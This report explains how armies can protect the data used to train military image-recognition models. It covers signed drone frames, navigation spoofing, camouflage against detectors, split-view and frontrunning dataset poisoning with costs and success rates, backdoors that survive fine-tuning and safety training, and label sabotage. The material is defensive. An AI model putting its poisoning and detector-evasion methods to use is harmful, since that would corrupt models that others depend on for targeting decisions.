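Each drone needs its own key, so one capture doesn't expose the whole fleet. When a unit loses contact with a drone, it should cancel that drone's key and reject anything the drone signs later. The captor may not need to extract the key if he can keep the chip running and make it sign false pictures.

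He could also backdate those pictures to before the crash. A ground station can defend against this by logging each hash it receives and its arrival time. The hash of a forged frame dated last Tuesday will not be in last Tuesday's log. The log cannot be used to verify pictures that the drone stored but never transmitted, so an army that recovers a drone after a week in enemy hands should not train a model on the pictures on its memory card.

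Losing a key through a fault is less serious. If the chip burns out, the drone cannot sign new frames, but anyone with the public key can still check the old ones.

Somebody also has to keep the list of which public key belongs to which drone. An intruder who can add his own key to that list can sign false data as if it came from a drone, without having to capture one. The NSA and its partners encourage using trusted certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys.

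### When a signature algorithm fails

The agencies also advise organisations to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most signature schemes now in use, and anyone who had one could forge the signature of a drone retired years earlier. Armies keep training footage for a long time, so its signatures need to stay secure for as long as the footage is kept.

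Choosing a new algorithm also carries a risk, as HAWK showed. HAWK is a signature scheme that researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere designed to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST advanced it to the third round of a US search for additional signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

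An Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography worked with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, which took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify an attack on HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. Cryptographers had estimated that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack reduced that to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal.

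HAWK came with a proof that anyone who could forge its signatures could also solve a certain mathematical problem. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof is still correct, but the designers had overestimated how hard the problem was. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, NIST has since marked HAWK as withdrawn. The firm advises its readers to keep moving to the standards NIST has already finalised.

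No army had to replace anything, because HAWK was not yet in service, and the attack doesn't affect NIST's other candidates. This was arguably a success for public testing. But a drone fleet may serve for ten years or more, and AI can now find such flaws in days, so it would be reckless to assume that none of the fleet's algorithms will fail while it is in service.

Armies should therefore buy chips that can accept a new algorithm. Otherwise, technicians will have to open every drone to replace the chip. The archive's keepers can also sign stored records again with a new algorithm, but they need to do this while the old one is still sound. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, nobody can tell a real signature from a fake.

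A drone could also sign each frame with two algorithms built on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both, though this would add data to an already crowded radio link. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes a similar hedge, in which NIST's nine candidates came from four mathematical families to guard against a breakthrough in any one of them.

### Authenticating the drone's position

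A signature protects whatever coordinates the camera received, so if someone has already spoofed the drone's navigation, the chip will sign the false position.

The US military and its allies have an encrypted GPS signal, M-code, partly for this reason. Only a receiver with the right key can use it, and an enemy without the key cannot produce a convincing copy. But the drone then carries the key, which is another secret the enemy may capture.

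Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered civilians a different kind of protection since July 2025. Its satellites add a form of digital signature to the data they broadcast, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. Receivers check the signature with public keys, so a captured receiver reveals no secret key. The service is free, and the signature does not slow the system down because it uses previously empty parts of the message.

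A receiver calculates its position from the satellites' locations and the time their signals take to arrive. Galileo's service authenticates the message containing the orbit and clock data, but an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late can change the apparent distance to a satellite without altering that message. EUSPA says the service makes such replays more difficult, but does not claim that it prevents them.

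A second service is meant to authenticate the distance measurement as well. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the satellites will broadcast an encrypted code on another frequency. The user downloads short pieces of that code in advance, encrypted with keys that the satellites have not yet released. The receiver records the signal, waits for the key, decrypts the piece and looks for it in the recording. A spoofer cannot prepare a matching signal because he doesn't have the key in time either. Testing began in December 2025, and the centre planned to encrypt the signal on nearly all the satellites during 2026.

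None of this keeps a drone on course when someone jams its satellite signal. IALA, an international body for marine navigation aids, notes that Galileo's authentication helps receivers detect spoofing but does not prevent it or protect against jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) also restricts the service to uses that do not affect the safety of human life, unless the user adds certified or otherwise approved systems. A targeting drone does affect human safety, so the restriction applies to it.

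The camera can easily record in each signed frame whether the position passed authentication, so engineers can later leave frames with doubtful positions out of any dataset in which location matters.

### Authentic pictures of false scenes

Even when every check works, a signed picture of a decoy tank is authentic but misleading. The NSA and its partners warn that content credentials, which are signed information about a media file's origin and edits, give context but do not by themselves show whether the content is true. In her 2019 primer, Kostopoulos also allowed for this problem, writing that an enemy might have data "deceptively altered at the point of collection".

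Audio has the same problem. Édouard Maurin recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because the Russians were listening. If a Russian unit had recorded the call and signed the file, the signature would have authenticated the recording even though the call was fake.

Kostopoulos based her warning about physical deception on a 2018 experiment in which Kevin Eykholt and his colleagues put stickers on a stop sign. She expected armies to face the same kind of trick on the battlefield.

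### Striped trucks in Ukraine

By the summer of 2026, Russian forces had begun painting military trucks with bold black and white stripes, while Ukraine was sending drones against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The stripes make a truck easier for a person to see, but experts who spoke to RFE/RL think they are aimed at the drones' software.

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explained why this might work. The Russian trucks in a model's training pictures were probably green, some with a "Z" on the side, so the model should be less accurate on trucks with a zebra pattern, which those pictures lack. Developers could train the model to recognize a broader range of vehicles, but he pointed out that nobody wants a detector for military buses that also picks out school buses.

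Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the paint. A truck with black and white swirls has already appeared. Russia has also put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models then had trouble recognising an aeroplane. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, adds that some Russian drones now have dazzling patterns of their own, presumably to confuse interceptors.

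These reports show that an army is trying to deceive image recognition in the field, but not that the paint saves trucks, since nobody has published a count of striped trucks that drones missed. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that Ukraine keeps adapting and that a human authorises every strike. If that is true of every strike, the stripes matter less for now, because the operator can see the truck. They would matter more if one operator had to watch several drones and looked only at what the software flagged.

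Laboratory results are more dramatic, but the test conditions are less like a battlefield. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale model cars. The physical test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* used a projector and 3D-printed scenes. The attack had a 100% success rate, but the detector still recognised some vehicles with a confidence of up to 0.71, which counted as misses because the threshold was 0.806. An army that set a lower threshold would have found some of those vehicles but had more false alarms. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many computer-designed patterns use colours that are hard to reproduce with real pigments and textiles.

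### Preparing a model for camouflage

A developer can shorten the repainting cycle by training on disguises before the enemy uses them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this at TNO, the Dutch institute behind the poisoning trial described earlier. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then ran it on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, which measures how accurately a detector finds, classifies and draws boxes around objects on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 on ordinary vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

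The researchers then used an image-editing model to add branches, nets and camouflage coverings to the training photographs. With one edited picture for every three originals, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, and the detector did as well as before on vehicles without camouflage. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised the score to 62.6, so nearly half of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles rather than from realistic camouflage.

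The improvement was uneven. On multi-spectral camouflage, which the image editor drew poorly, the score dropped from 75.4 to 70.9. Stein and colleagues reversed the loss by first adapting the editor to that camouflage with only 14 pairs of pictures. An army preparing for zebra stripes would face the same difficulty, because it would have to guess roughly what the enemy will paint. The test photographs were also mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to find, though still hard to identify. A drone often has trouble finding the vehicle as well as identifying it.

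This defence also creates work for the people who keep the provenance record. Whoever edits a picture has to sign the new version, as with any other revision, and record that the nets are artificial. Otherwise a later user cannot tell the picture from a forgery.

### Comparing different sensors

Analysts quoted in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* point out that paint which confuses an ordinary camera may do little to a thermal one. Fooling several sensors at once is harder than fooling one.

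Wang, Lin and colleagues at Fuzhou University in China built such a system, described in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026). Their drone carries three cameras. One is infrared, one separates light into 25 bands, and one measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. This direction differs between light from metal or paint and light from leaves. Each camera has its own detector. The system accepts a vehicle if at least two detectors find the same type of vehicle in the same place. It rejects a vehicle that only one detector finds, unless that detector's confidence is above 0.75.

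The combination scored 82.7, against 77.2 for polarisation, the best single sensor. It found 70% of the vehicles instead of 62%, but slightly fewer of its reports were correct (89.9%, against 91.7% for polarisation alone). Combining sensors helped mostly by finding vehicles that one of them had missed. These figures are not comparable with TNO's because the scoring was more lenient.

That helps an army find hidden trucks more than it helps one expose decoys. In one test, the infrared camera did not detect a metal tank because bare metal gives off little heat radiation. A cold decoy could produce the same result, with two sensors reporting a tank and the third reporting nothing. Under the two-vote rule, the system would accept both the metal tank and the decoy. Other evidence can distinguish them. Kostopoulos lists ground sensors that pick up the vibration of moving vehicles, and intelligence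 methods that find tank tracks in the terrain. A decoy that never moves produces neither, although a patient enemy can add fake tracks and a heater.

Attackers can also target the comparison itself. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images, making objects appear misaligned between the two. The Chinese system also depends heavily on alignment. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that matches the scale of images from different cameras, its score fell from 82.7 to 26.

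For that reason, the drone should sign each sensor's picture separately, as well as the combined verdict. If the tank turns out to be plywood, an analyst can then see which sensor had detected nothing.

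## Protecting every stage: collection from outside sources

A drone can digitally sign the frames it films, but few armies can train a good model on their own footage alone. Most also use images from allies, commercial satellite firms and the web, and these often lack a signature from whoever took them. Each source is vulnerable to manipulation at a different point.

| Source | Where an enemy can interfere | Main measure |
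|---|---|---|
| The army's own drones | The radio link and the ground station | Encrypt the link and verify each frame's signature |
| Allies | The ally's archive, or the network between the two archives | Compare the files with signed hashes that the ally sends separately |
| Commercial satellite firms | The firm's servers and image-processing software | Verify the firm's signature and ask for the unprocessed image too |
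| The web | The page itself, which its owner or a visitor can change at any time | Quarantine the file and record its address and the time of download |

### Checks at intake

For transfers between networks, the NSA and its partners recommend strong encryption, for example through TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS stops outsiders from reading a file or changing it unnoticed during the transfer, but it doesn't protect the file before or after. If an intruder has already edited a truck out of a picture in an ally's archive, TLS won't reveal the change, so allies should hash each picture when they first archive it rather than waiting until export.

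New files then go into quarantine, a store with no connection to the computers that train models. Staff compare the hashes, scan for malicious code and look for contradictions, such as a photo of a truck on a desert road with coordinates in the North Sea. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data, but an army may still want to keep an isolated copy, because a doctored picture is evidence of what the enemy wants the model to learn.

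The army signs the files that pass screening, so any later change by an insider will be detectable. Screening will miss some well-made forgeries, however, and these will be signed too. The agencies recommend checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developers should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The provenance record shows who sent each file, when it arrived, which checks it passed and which models were trained on it. Suppose an ally reports in June that intruders have been in its archive since March. The army can use a good record to withdraw every file it has received from that ally since March and list the models trained on them. Without such a record, it must throw out everything the ally ever sent or go on trusting all of it.

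Some records will have gaps. If an ally refuses to explain how it got a picture, the record can only name the ally. Satellite firms usually correct and crop their images before delivery, so the file a customer verifies differs from what the satellite recorded. Having the unprocessed image helps, although it comes from the same firm.

### Links that outlive their owners

Some of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Publishers do this for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. One entry might link to a picture on a hobbyist's website with the caption "military truck in snow". If the hobbyist stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. The caption in the list stays the same, so a model trained on a later download will learn to associate the new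 picture with a military truck in snow.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this attack split-view poisoning and calculated its cost. They searched for lapsed domains in 2022 and used prices from July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures it lists. The May 2025 guidance relies on this research for its estimate that effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some.

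To test whether such a small share matters, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset, about one in 400,000. They chose captions whose pictures were hosted on domains costing no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in the way they intended in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests for pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

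Nobody appears to have repeated the price survey since 2023, but people still buy expired domains in bulk. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026. That count is not specific to AI datasets. One buyer, which controls more than 10,000 domains, wants expired names for the visitors and reputation they bring.

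Researchers also still work from lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected 100,000 pictures from one such list and had to keep drawing replacements for dead links. The program checked that each file arrived complete, but a complete file may not be the picture the original annotators saw.

### What stored hashes can and cannot fix

To prevent split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend that the publisher store a hash of every picture. The user's software recalculates the hash on download and discards any picture that does not match. Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish such hashes, and report adding a checking option to the most popular download program. The $60 attack therefore fails against a user who turns the check on. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

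A strict check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others, yet a developer who applied the check would lose more than 60% of the surviving pictures. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different picture to produce the same hash.

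The dataset COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble. On the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. A publisher who calculates the hashes only at release may therefore certify an attacker's picture. For an army, the simplest protection is to download the pictures once, screen them, and keep and sign that copy, if copyright and storage costs allow it.

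### Pages edited just before a scheduled copy

Developers who train models on Wikipedia use its official copies rather than the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a false statement that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. An attacker who knows the copying schedule can make an edit just beforehand. The agencies call this frontrunning poisoning.

In 2022 Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They made no malicious edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing history that a well-timed one would get into the copy 6.5% of the time.

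The agencies overstate the danger when they present this as a finding that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The researchers expected limits on editing and bans on abusive users to keep anyone from reaching that share. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds, about 1 in 15. An attacker targeting one article on one type of truck can try again at the next copy. The chance was higher in 22 of the 35 other language editions the researchers studied, and reached 25% in one.

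Wikipedia could copy articles in random order to make it harder to guess when a given article will be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, roughly 90% of malicious edits would not be copied (1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90). An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would have better odds.

Wikipedia could also hold each copy back while trusted editors finish their review. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. An army doesn't control Wikipedia's timetable, but it can get much the same benefit by downloading a copy, waiting, and removing any changes that editors have since reversed.

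Neither measure stops an edit that editors see no reason to undo. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how edits by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's rules and survived normal review. Nobody was deceived in that case, but a government could just as patiently add true but one-sided material about a war.

### Agreement among websites

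Most web pages have no editors whose corrections a collector could wait for, and no original version to hash. Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some of those pages let visitors comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced real comments with false ones in stored copies, 71.9% of the false comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages.

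At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting comments on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the number the UK AI Security Institute and its partners planted in their experiment. Software can post on that scale. But Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on live websites, some of which would have blocked the software.

For web-crawled data, the NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement among websites. A developer might accept a picture captioned "military truck" only if the same picture and caption appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

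This works only if the websites are independent, which can't be established by counting pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics laboratory, found 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl for November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A developer who treated each page as an independent source would count the same propagandist about 40,000 times. Counting owners would be better, but owners can hide behind front companies.

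Finding a page in the archive does not prove that a model learned from it. When DFRLab gave a Meta model the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT and asked it to continue, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Most of the Pravda pages appeared after the model's training had ended, so the test could not show whether models learn from them.

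Requiring sources to agree creates another problem for an army, because the newest pictures are the least likely to have spread. The first photograph of a truck under a new kind of netting may exist only on one soldier's social media account. A rule that an image must appear on ten websites would exclude that photograph but admit a ten-year-old publicity photograph. As a fallback, the agencies advise that an organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data should not use them until some system of trust exists.

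### Content credentials show origin

Content credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. Most follow C2PA, a standard developed by a coalition including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the NSA wrote with Australian, British and Canadian partners, compares credentials to the nutrition label on food.

An intake officer can learn from a credential that a certain company's camera took a picture and that somebody later cropped it. Like any signature, the credential cannot show whether the truck in the picture is a wooden decoy. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), says that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Even the date may be wrong. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard promises only to reveal tampering with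 the credential and certain parts of the file, and argues that it should also ensure that the camera and the checker agree on the time.

The record of an image's origin can be false. *Signing Right Away* (2025) reports that signing software on an ordinary device certifies only the pixels it receives. The same weakness lets an enemy feed false images to a captured drone's chip. Young and colleagues recommend secure hardware inside the device and conclude that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence provenance. That is a problem for armies, since many of their cameras work offline.

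In September 2025, the camera maker Nikon learned that its Z6 III could be made to sign a fake image as genuine. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how Adam Horshack, a photographer, generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane with AI, converted it to Nikon's file format and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. Nikon suspended the service and cancelled every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The cancellation also removed the backing for honest photographers' pictures, while some checking websites continued to accept the forgeries, heise online's *Photo news* reports. Intake software therefore needs to check certificates against an up-to-date list of cancellations as well as verify signatures.

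Most pictures from the web will arrive without credentials. Creators choose whether to add them, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An army that accepted only credentialed pictures would lose most battlefield footage from social media. If it treated a missing credential as neutral, a forger could avoid the check by leaving the credential off. Even so, the NSA and its partners advise against distrusting a picture just because it lacks credentials, since people may withhold them for privacy or other legitimate reasons.

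An invisible watermark in the picture may survive a screenshot and link back to the full record stored elsewhere. If the watermark doesn't match the signed history, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

### Models trained on data the army never saw

The developers of a truck detector may start with a company's foundation model and add a few thousand drone frames. Even if the army checks every frame, the detector can still inherit whatever the company's model learned from a lapsed domain.

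It is uncertain how much of the manipulation survives the adaptation. Graf and colleagues trained language models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, 0.1% of the training text, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After further training on clean examples, less than 3 points remained. These models were small by current standards, and a general preference may fade more easily than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during original training survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

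*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes fully vetting outside datasets and models as impractical for any single organisation. Buyers often cannot see the training data, so the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models. Removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

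The NSA and its partners want the model's developer to give assurances about its data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A company can honestly certify this and still deliver a poisoned model, because it may not know that some of the data was compromised. The agencies admit that filtering data on this scale is a best-effort task and that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They ask suppliers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results.

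A good assurance can still establish which datasets the company used, when it downloaded them, whether it checked the hashes and how it tested its filters. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, an army that has recorded these details can tell which of its models were built from it. It could not do this with only a promise that the data are "clean".

Even clean data would not guarantee a safe model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these weaknesses much like planted backdoors. Even without tampering, a detector trained only on images of trucks on roads might miss one parked in a field.

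The file that contains the model needs its own intake check. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024. These models exploited a file format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file, and more were still being found a year later. Smith and Ingram recommend verifying the file's hash or signature and testing the model in isolation before connecting it to anything else. When the supplier releases a new version, the army needs a new assurance as well as a new signature, because the supplier may have trained that version on different data.

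## Protecting every stage: organisation, labels and access

After files pass the intake checks, staff still have to clean them, label them, merge them with other files and store the result before a model can train on them. Each of these steps changes the data, so a signature from the drone's camera is of limited help. An army has to know who made each change and whether it was correct.

### From drone footage to a training set

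Besides discarding blurred frames, staff correct wrong dates and remove duplicates. Drone video is full of near-duplicates because a truck looks almost the same from one frame to the next. The NSA and its partners warn that duplicates can make a model worse at handling new data. They also advise keeping training and test data apart. If a developer splits a video's frames at random between the two sets, frame 120 may be used for training and frame 121 for testing, and the detector will score well because it was trained on a nearly identical image of the same truck.

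When an annotator draws a box around a truck and labels it, the software stores four numbers for the box and one for the class, which comes from a fixed list.

Merging datasets can introduce errors without enemy involvement. If class 3 means "ambulance" in one army's list and "artillery" in an ally's, a careless merge will label every gun in the ally's pictures as an ambulance. The merged set then goes onto a server that annotators, developers and administrators can all access.

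### Why a changed label can matter more than a changed picture

An attacker can make a model mistake ambulances for military trucks by editing many pictures well enough to fool a reviewer, but changing the labels is easier. He changes one number per picture and leaves the picture itself untouched, so the camera's signature remains valid. If he can edit the class list so that class 3 reads "military truck" instead of "ambulance", that single edit relabels every ambulance in the set.

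The attack in Kostopoulos's primer, in which a model learns to treat ambulances and hospitals as valid targets, could work this way. The model learns from the relabelled pictures that a white van with a red cross is a military truck. It may be highly confident in this answer because the examples are labelled consistently. If the intruder has also changed the test labels, the model will pass its tests because they count the wrong answer as correct.

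Wholesale relabelling is easy to spot, since anyone who searches the dataset for ambulances will find none. A more careful attacker would relabel only the ambulances parked beside army vehicles, where an honest annotator might make the same mistake. Kostopoulos also describes an attack in which the intruder changes the heat threshold at which a weapon responds, which involves no pictures. Class lists and thresholds therefore need as much protection as labels.

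### What three independent labellers can achieve

A common defence is to have several people label each picture without seeing one another's answers. Suppose that three annotators each decide whether a frame shows a military truck, and that each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%. In a set of 5 million frames, that means roughly 36,000 wrong labels instead of 250,000.

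Sabotage changes the result because a saboteur who votes wrongly on a chosen frame needs only one of the other two voters to make a mistake, which happens nearly 10% of the time. Two saboteurs who collude win every vote. A stricter rule sends any disagreement to an expert. The table gives the share of chosen frames that end up with a wrong label, assuming the expert is always right.

| Labellers | Majority decides | Expert settles any disagreement |
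|---|---|---|
| Three honest | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| One saboteur, two honest | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Two colluding, one honest | 100% | 5% |

The stricter rule is much safer, but about 14% of all frames would go to the expert even if everyone were honest.

Random assignment makes collusion harder. If five of 100 annotators work for the enemy and software picks three annotators at random for each frame, at least two of the five will share only about 0.6% of frames, and they cannot choose which. In a dataset of 5 million frames, that is still about 30,000.

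This arithmetic assumes that honest annotators make mistakes independently, but those who follow the same handbook often don't. If the handbook wrongly describes every vehicle under a net as a decoy, all three annotators will agree on the wrong answer and nobody will call the expert.

### Hidden tests, expert review and vetting

A supervisor can test annotators by mixing in frames whose correct labels are known. These hidden tests are good at exposing careless workers but less good at exposing a patient saboteur. An honest annotator with a 5% error rate will fail about 25 of 500 tests, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by five. Someone with the same error rate who also falsifies 1% of his labels will fail about five more, which is too few to stand out.

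Supervisors can catch more tampering by testing the labels an enemy would most want to change. An annotator who labels ordinary trucks almost perfectly but gets three ambulances out of ten wrong deserves a closer look, even if his overall score is good. The tests should also include vehicles with odd markings, because someone planting a backdoor may mislabel only the trucks with the marking that triggers it.

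Expert reviewers know more about vehicles than most annotators, but they are insiders too, and their decisions override everyone else's. A second expert should therefore recheck a random sample of those decisions.

Vetting lowers the chance of hiring a saboteur, but it won't help if someone later blackmails an annotator or steals his password. Some organisations have nonetheless relied on trust. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020), a Marine Corps chief analyst told auditors that his network faced no threats, because it had no internet connection and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors replied that authorised staff could easily commit sabotage or espionage.

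### Labelling companies

Armies hire companies to do much of the labelling because of its volume. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, announced its largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years, to support its Maven programme and others (NGA, 2024). It awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The Virginia company also offers Ukrainian drone footage for training, and Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* describes it as a specialist in labelling for classified systems. Using a single contractor makes it easier to enforce one standard, but an intruder there could reach labels for several programmes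 at once.

The best-documented failures are at companies that serve commercial AI developers. Scale AI was supposed to employ experts on a project to train Google's systems. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by Futurism, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text. They seem to have been cutting corners rather than serving an enemy, but a project that struggles to keep out gibberish is unlikely to catch careful sabotage.

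Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026) explains in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login details. Developers found and removed it within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples.

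Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers among the exposed material.

These accounts describe theft, and none reports altered labels. But a thief with an annotator's login could change labels under that annotator's name, and vetting the annotator would not prevent this. A leaked list of a military contractor's annotators would also give a foreign intelligence service people to bribe or threaten. The Pentagon has begun to require cybersecurity certification from its contractors, but labels stored on a secure network can still be wrong.

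### Recording every change

The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. For example, if an annotator changes the label on frame 120 from "unknown" to "military truck", the log records the frame's hash, both labels, the annotator's name, the time, the reason and the hash of the previous entry, and the annotator signs the new entry.

The entries form a chain, like the drone's signed frames. To hide a change to one entry, an administrator would need the secret keys of everyone who signed that entry or a later one. The administrator could still delete entries from the end of the chain, so a separate organisation should receive a copy of the latest hash every day. The agencies aim to prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected.

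The log also lets developers freeze the dataset in numbered versions. Each version is a signed list of every picture's hash and label, and the developers record which version they used to train each model. Suppose version 12 has 400 fewer pictures labelled as ambulances than version 11, and a comparison shows that one annotator's account relabelled all 400 as military trucks in one night. The army can go back to version 11, withdraw the models trained on version 12 and ask the annotator what happened. The annotator may have sabotaged the data, misread an instruction or had a password stolen.

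None of this happens unless somebody compares the versions. The agencies also accept that an organisation may need to delete old material, so the log cannot stay complete forever. When the organisation deletes a picture, it can keep the hash and a signed entry that explains the deletion.

The agencies' rule of aborting a training run when the database fails its check is strict but sensible, because developers cannot easily remove the effects of false data from a trained model. However, an enemy who cannot forge a label may still be able to halt training by damaging one entry. The army should therefore store the last verified version of the database separately, so that it can train on that while auditors examine the newer one. A passed check proves only that nobody bypassed the log, so the run will still go ahead if an annotator signs a false label in the ordinary way.

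### Controlling who can change what

Traditional network security checks people when they sign in and then lets them move around fairly freely. Zero trust checks every request because defenders presume that an enemy is already inside, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains. These checks make it harder for an intruder who steals an annotator's password to get from the labelling software to the archive.

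The checks need rules, which can be based on a person's role. Under role-based access, an annotator can propose a label, a reviewer can approve it and a developer can only read it. Attribute-based access rules also depend on other facts, such as the person's clearance, the device, the time of day and the sensitivity of the file. For example, the software might let an annotator work on drone footage from an office computer at noon but refuse access from an unknown laptop at three in the morning.

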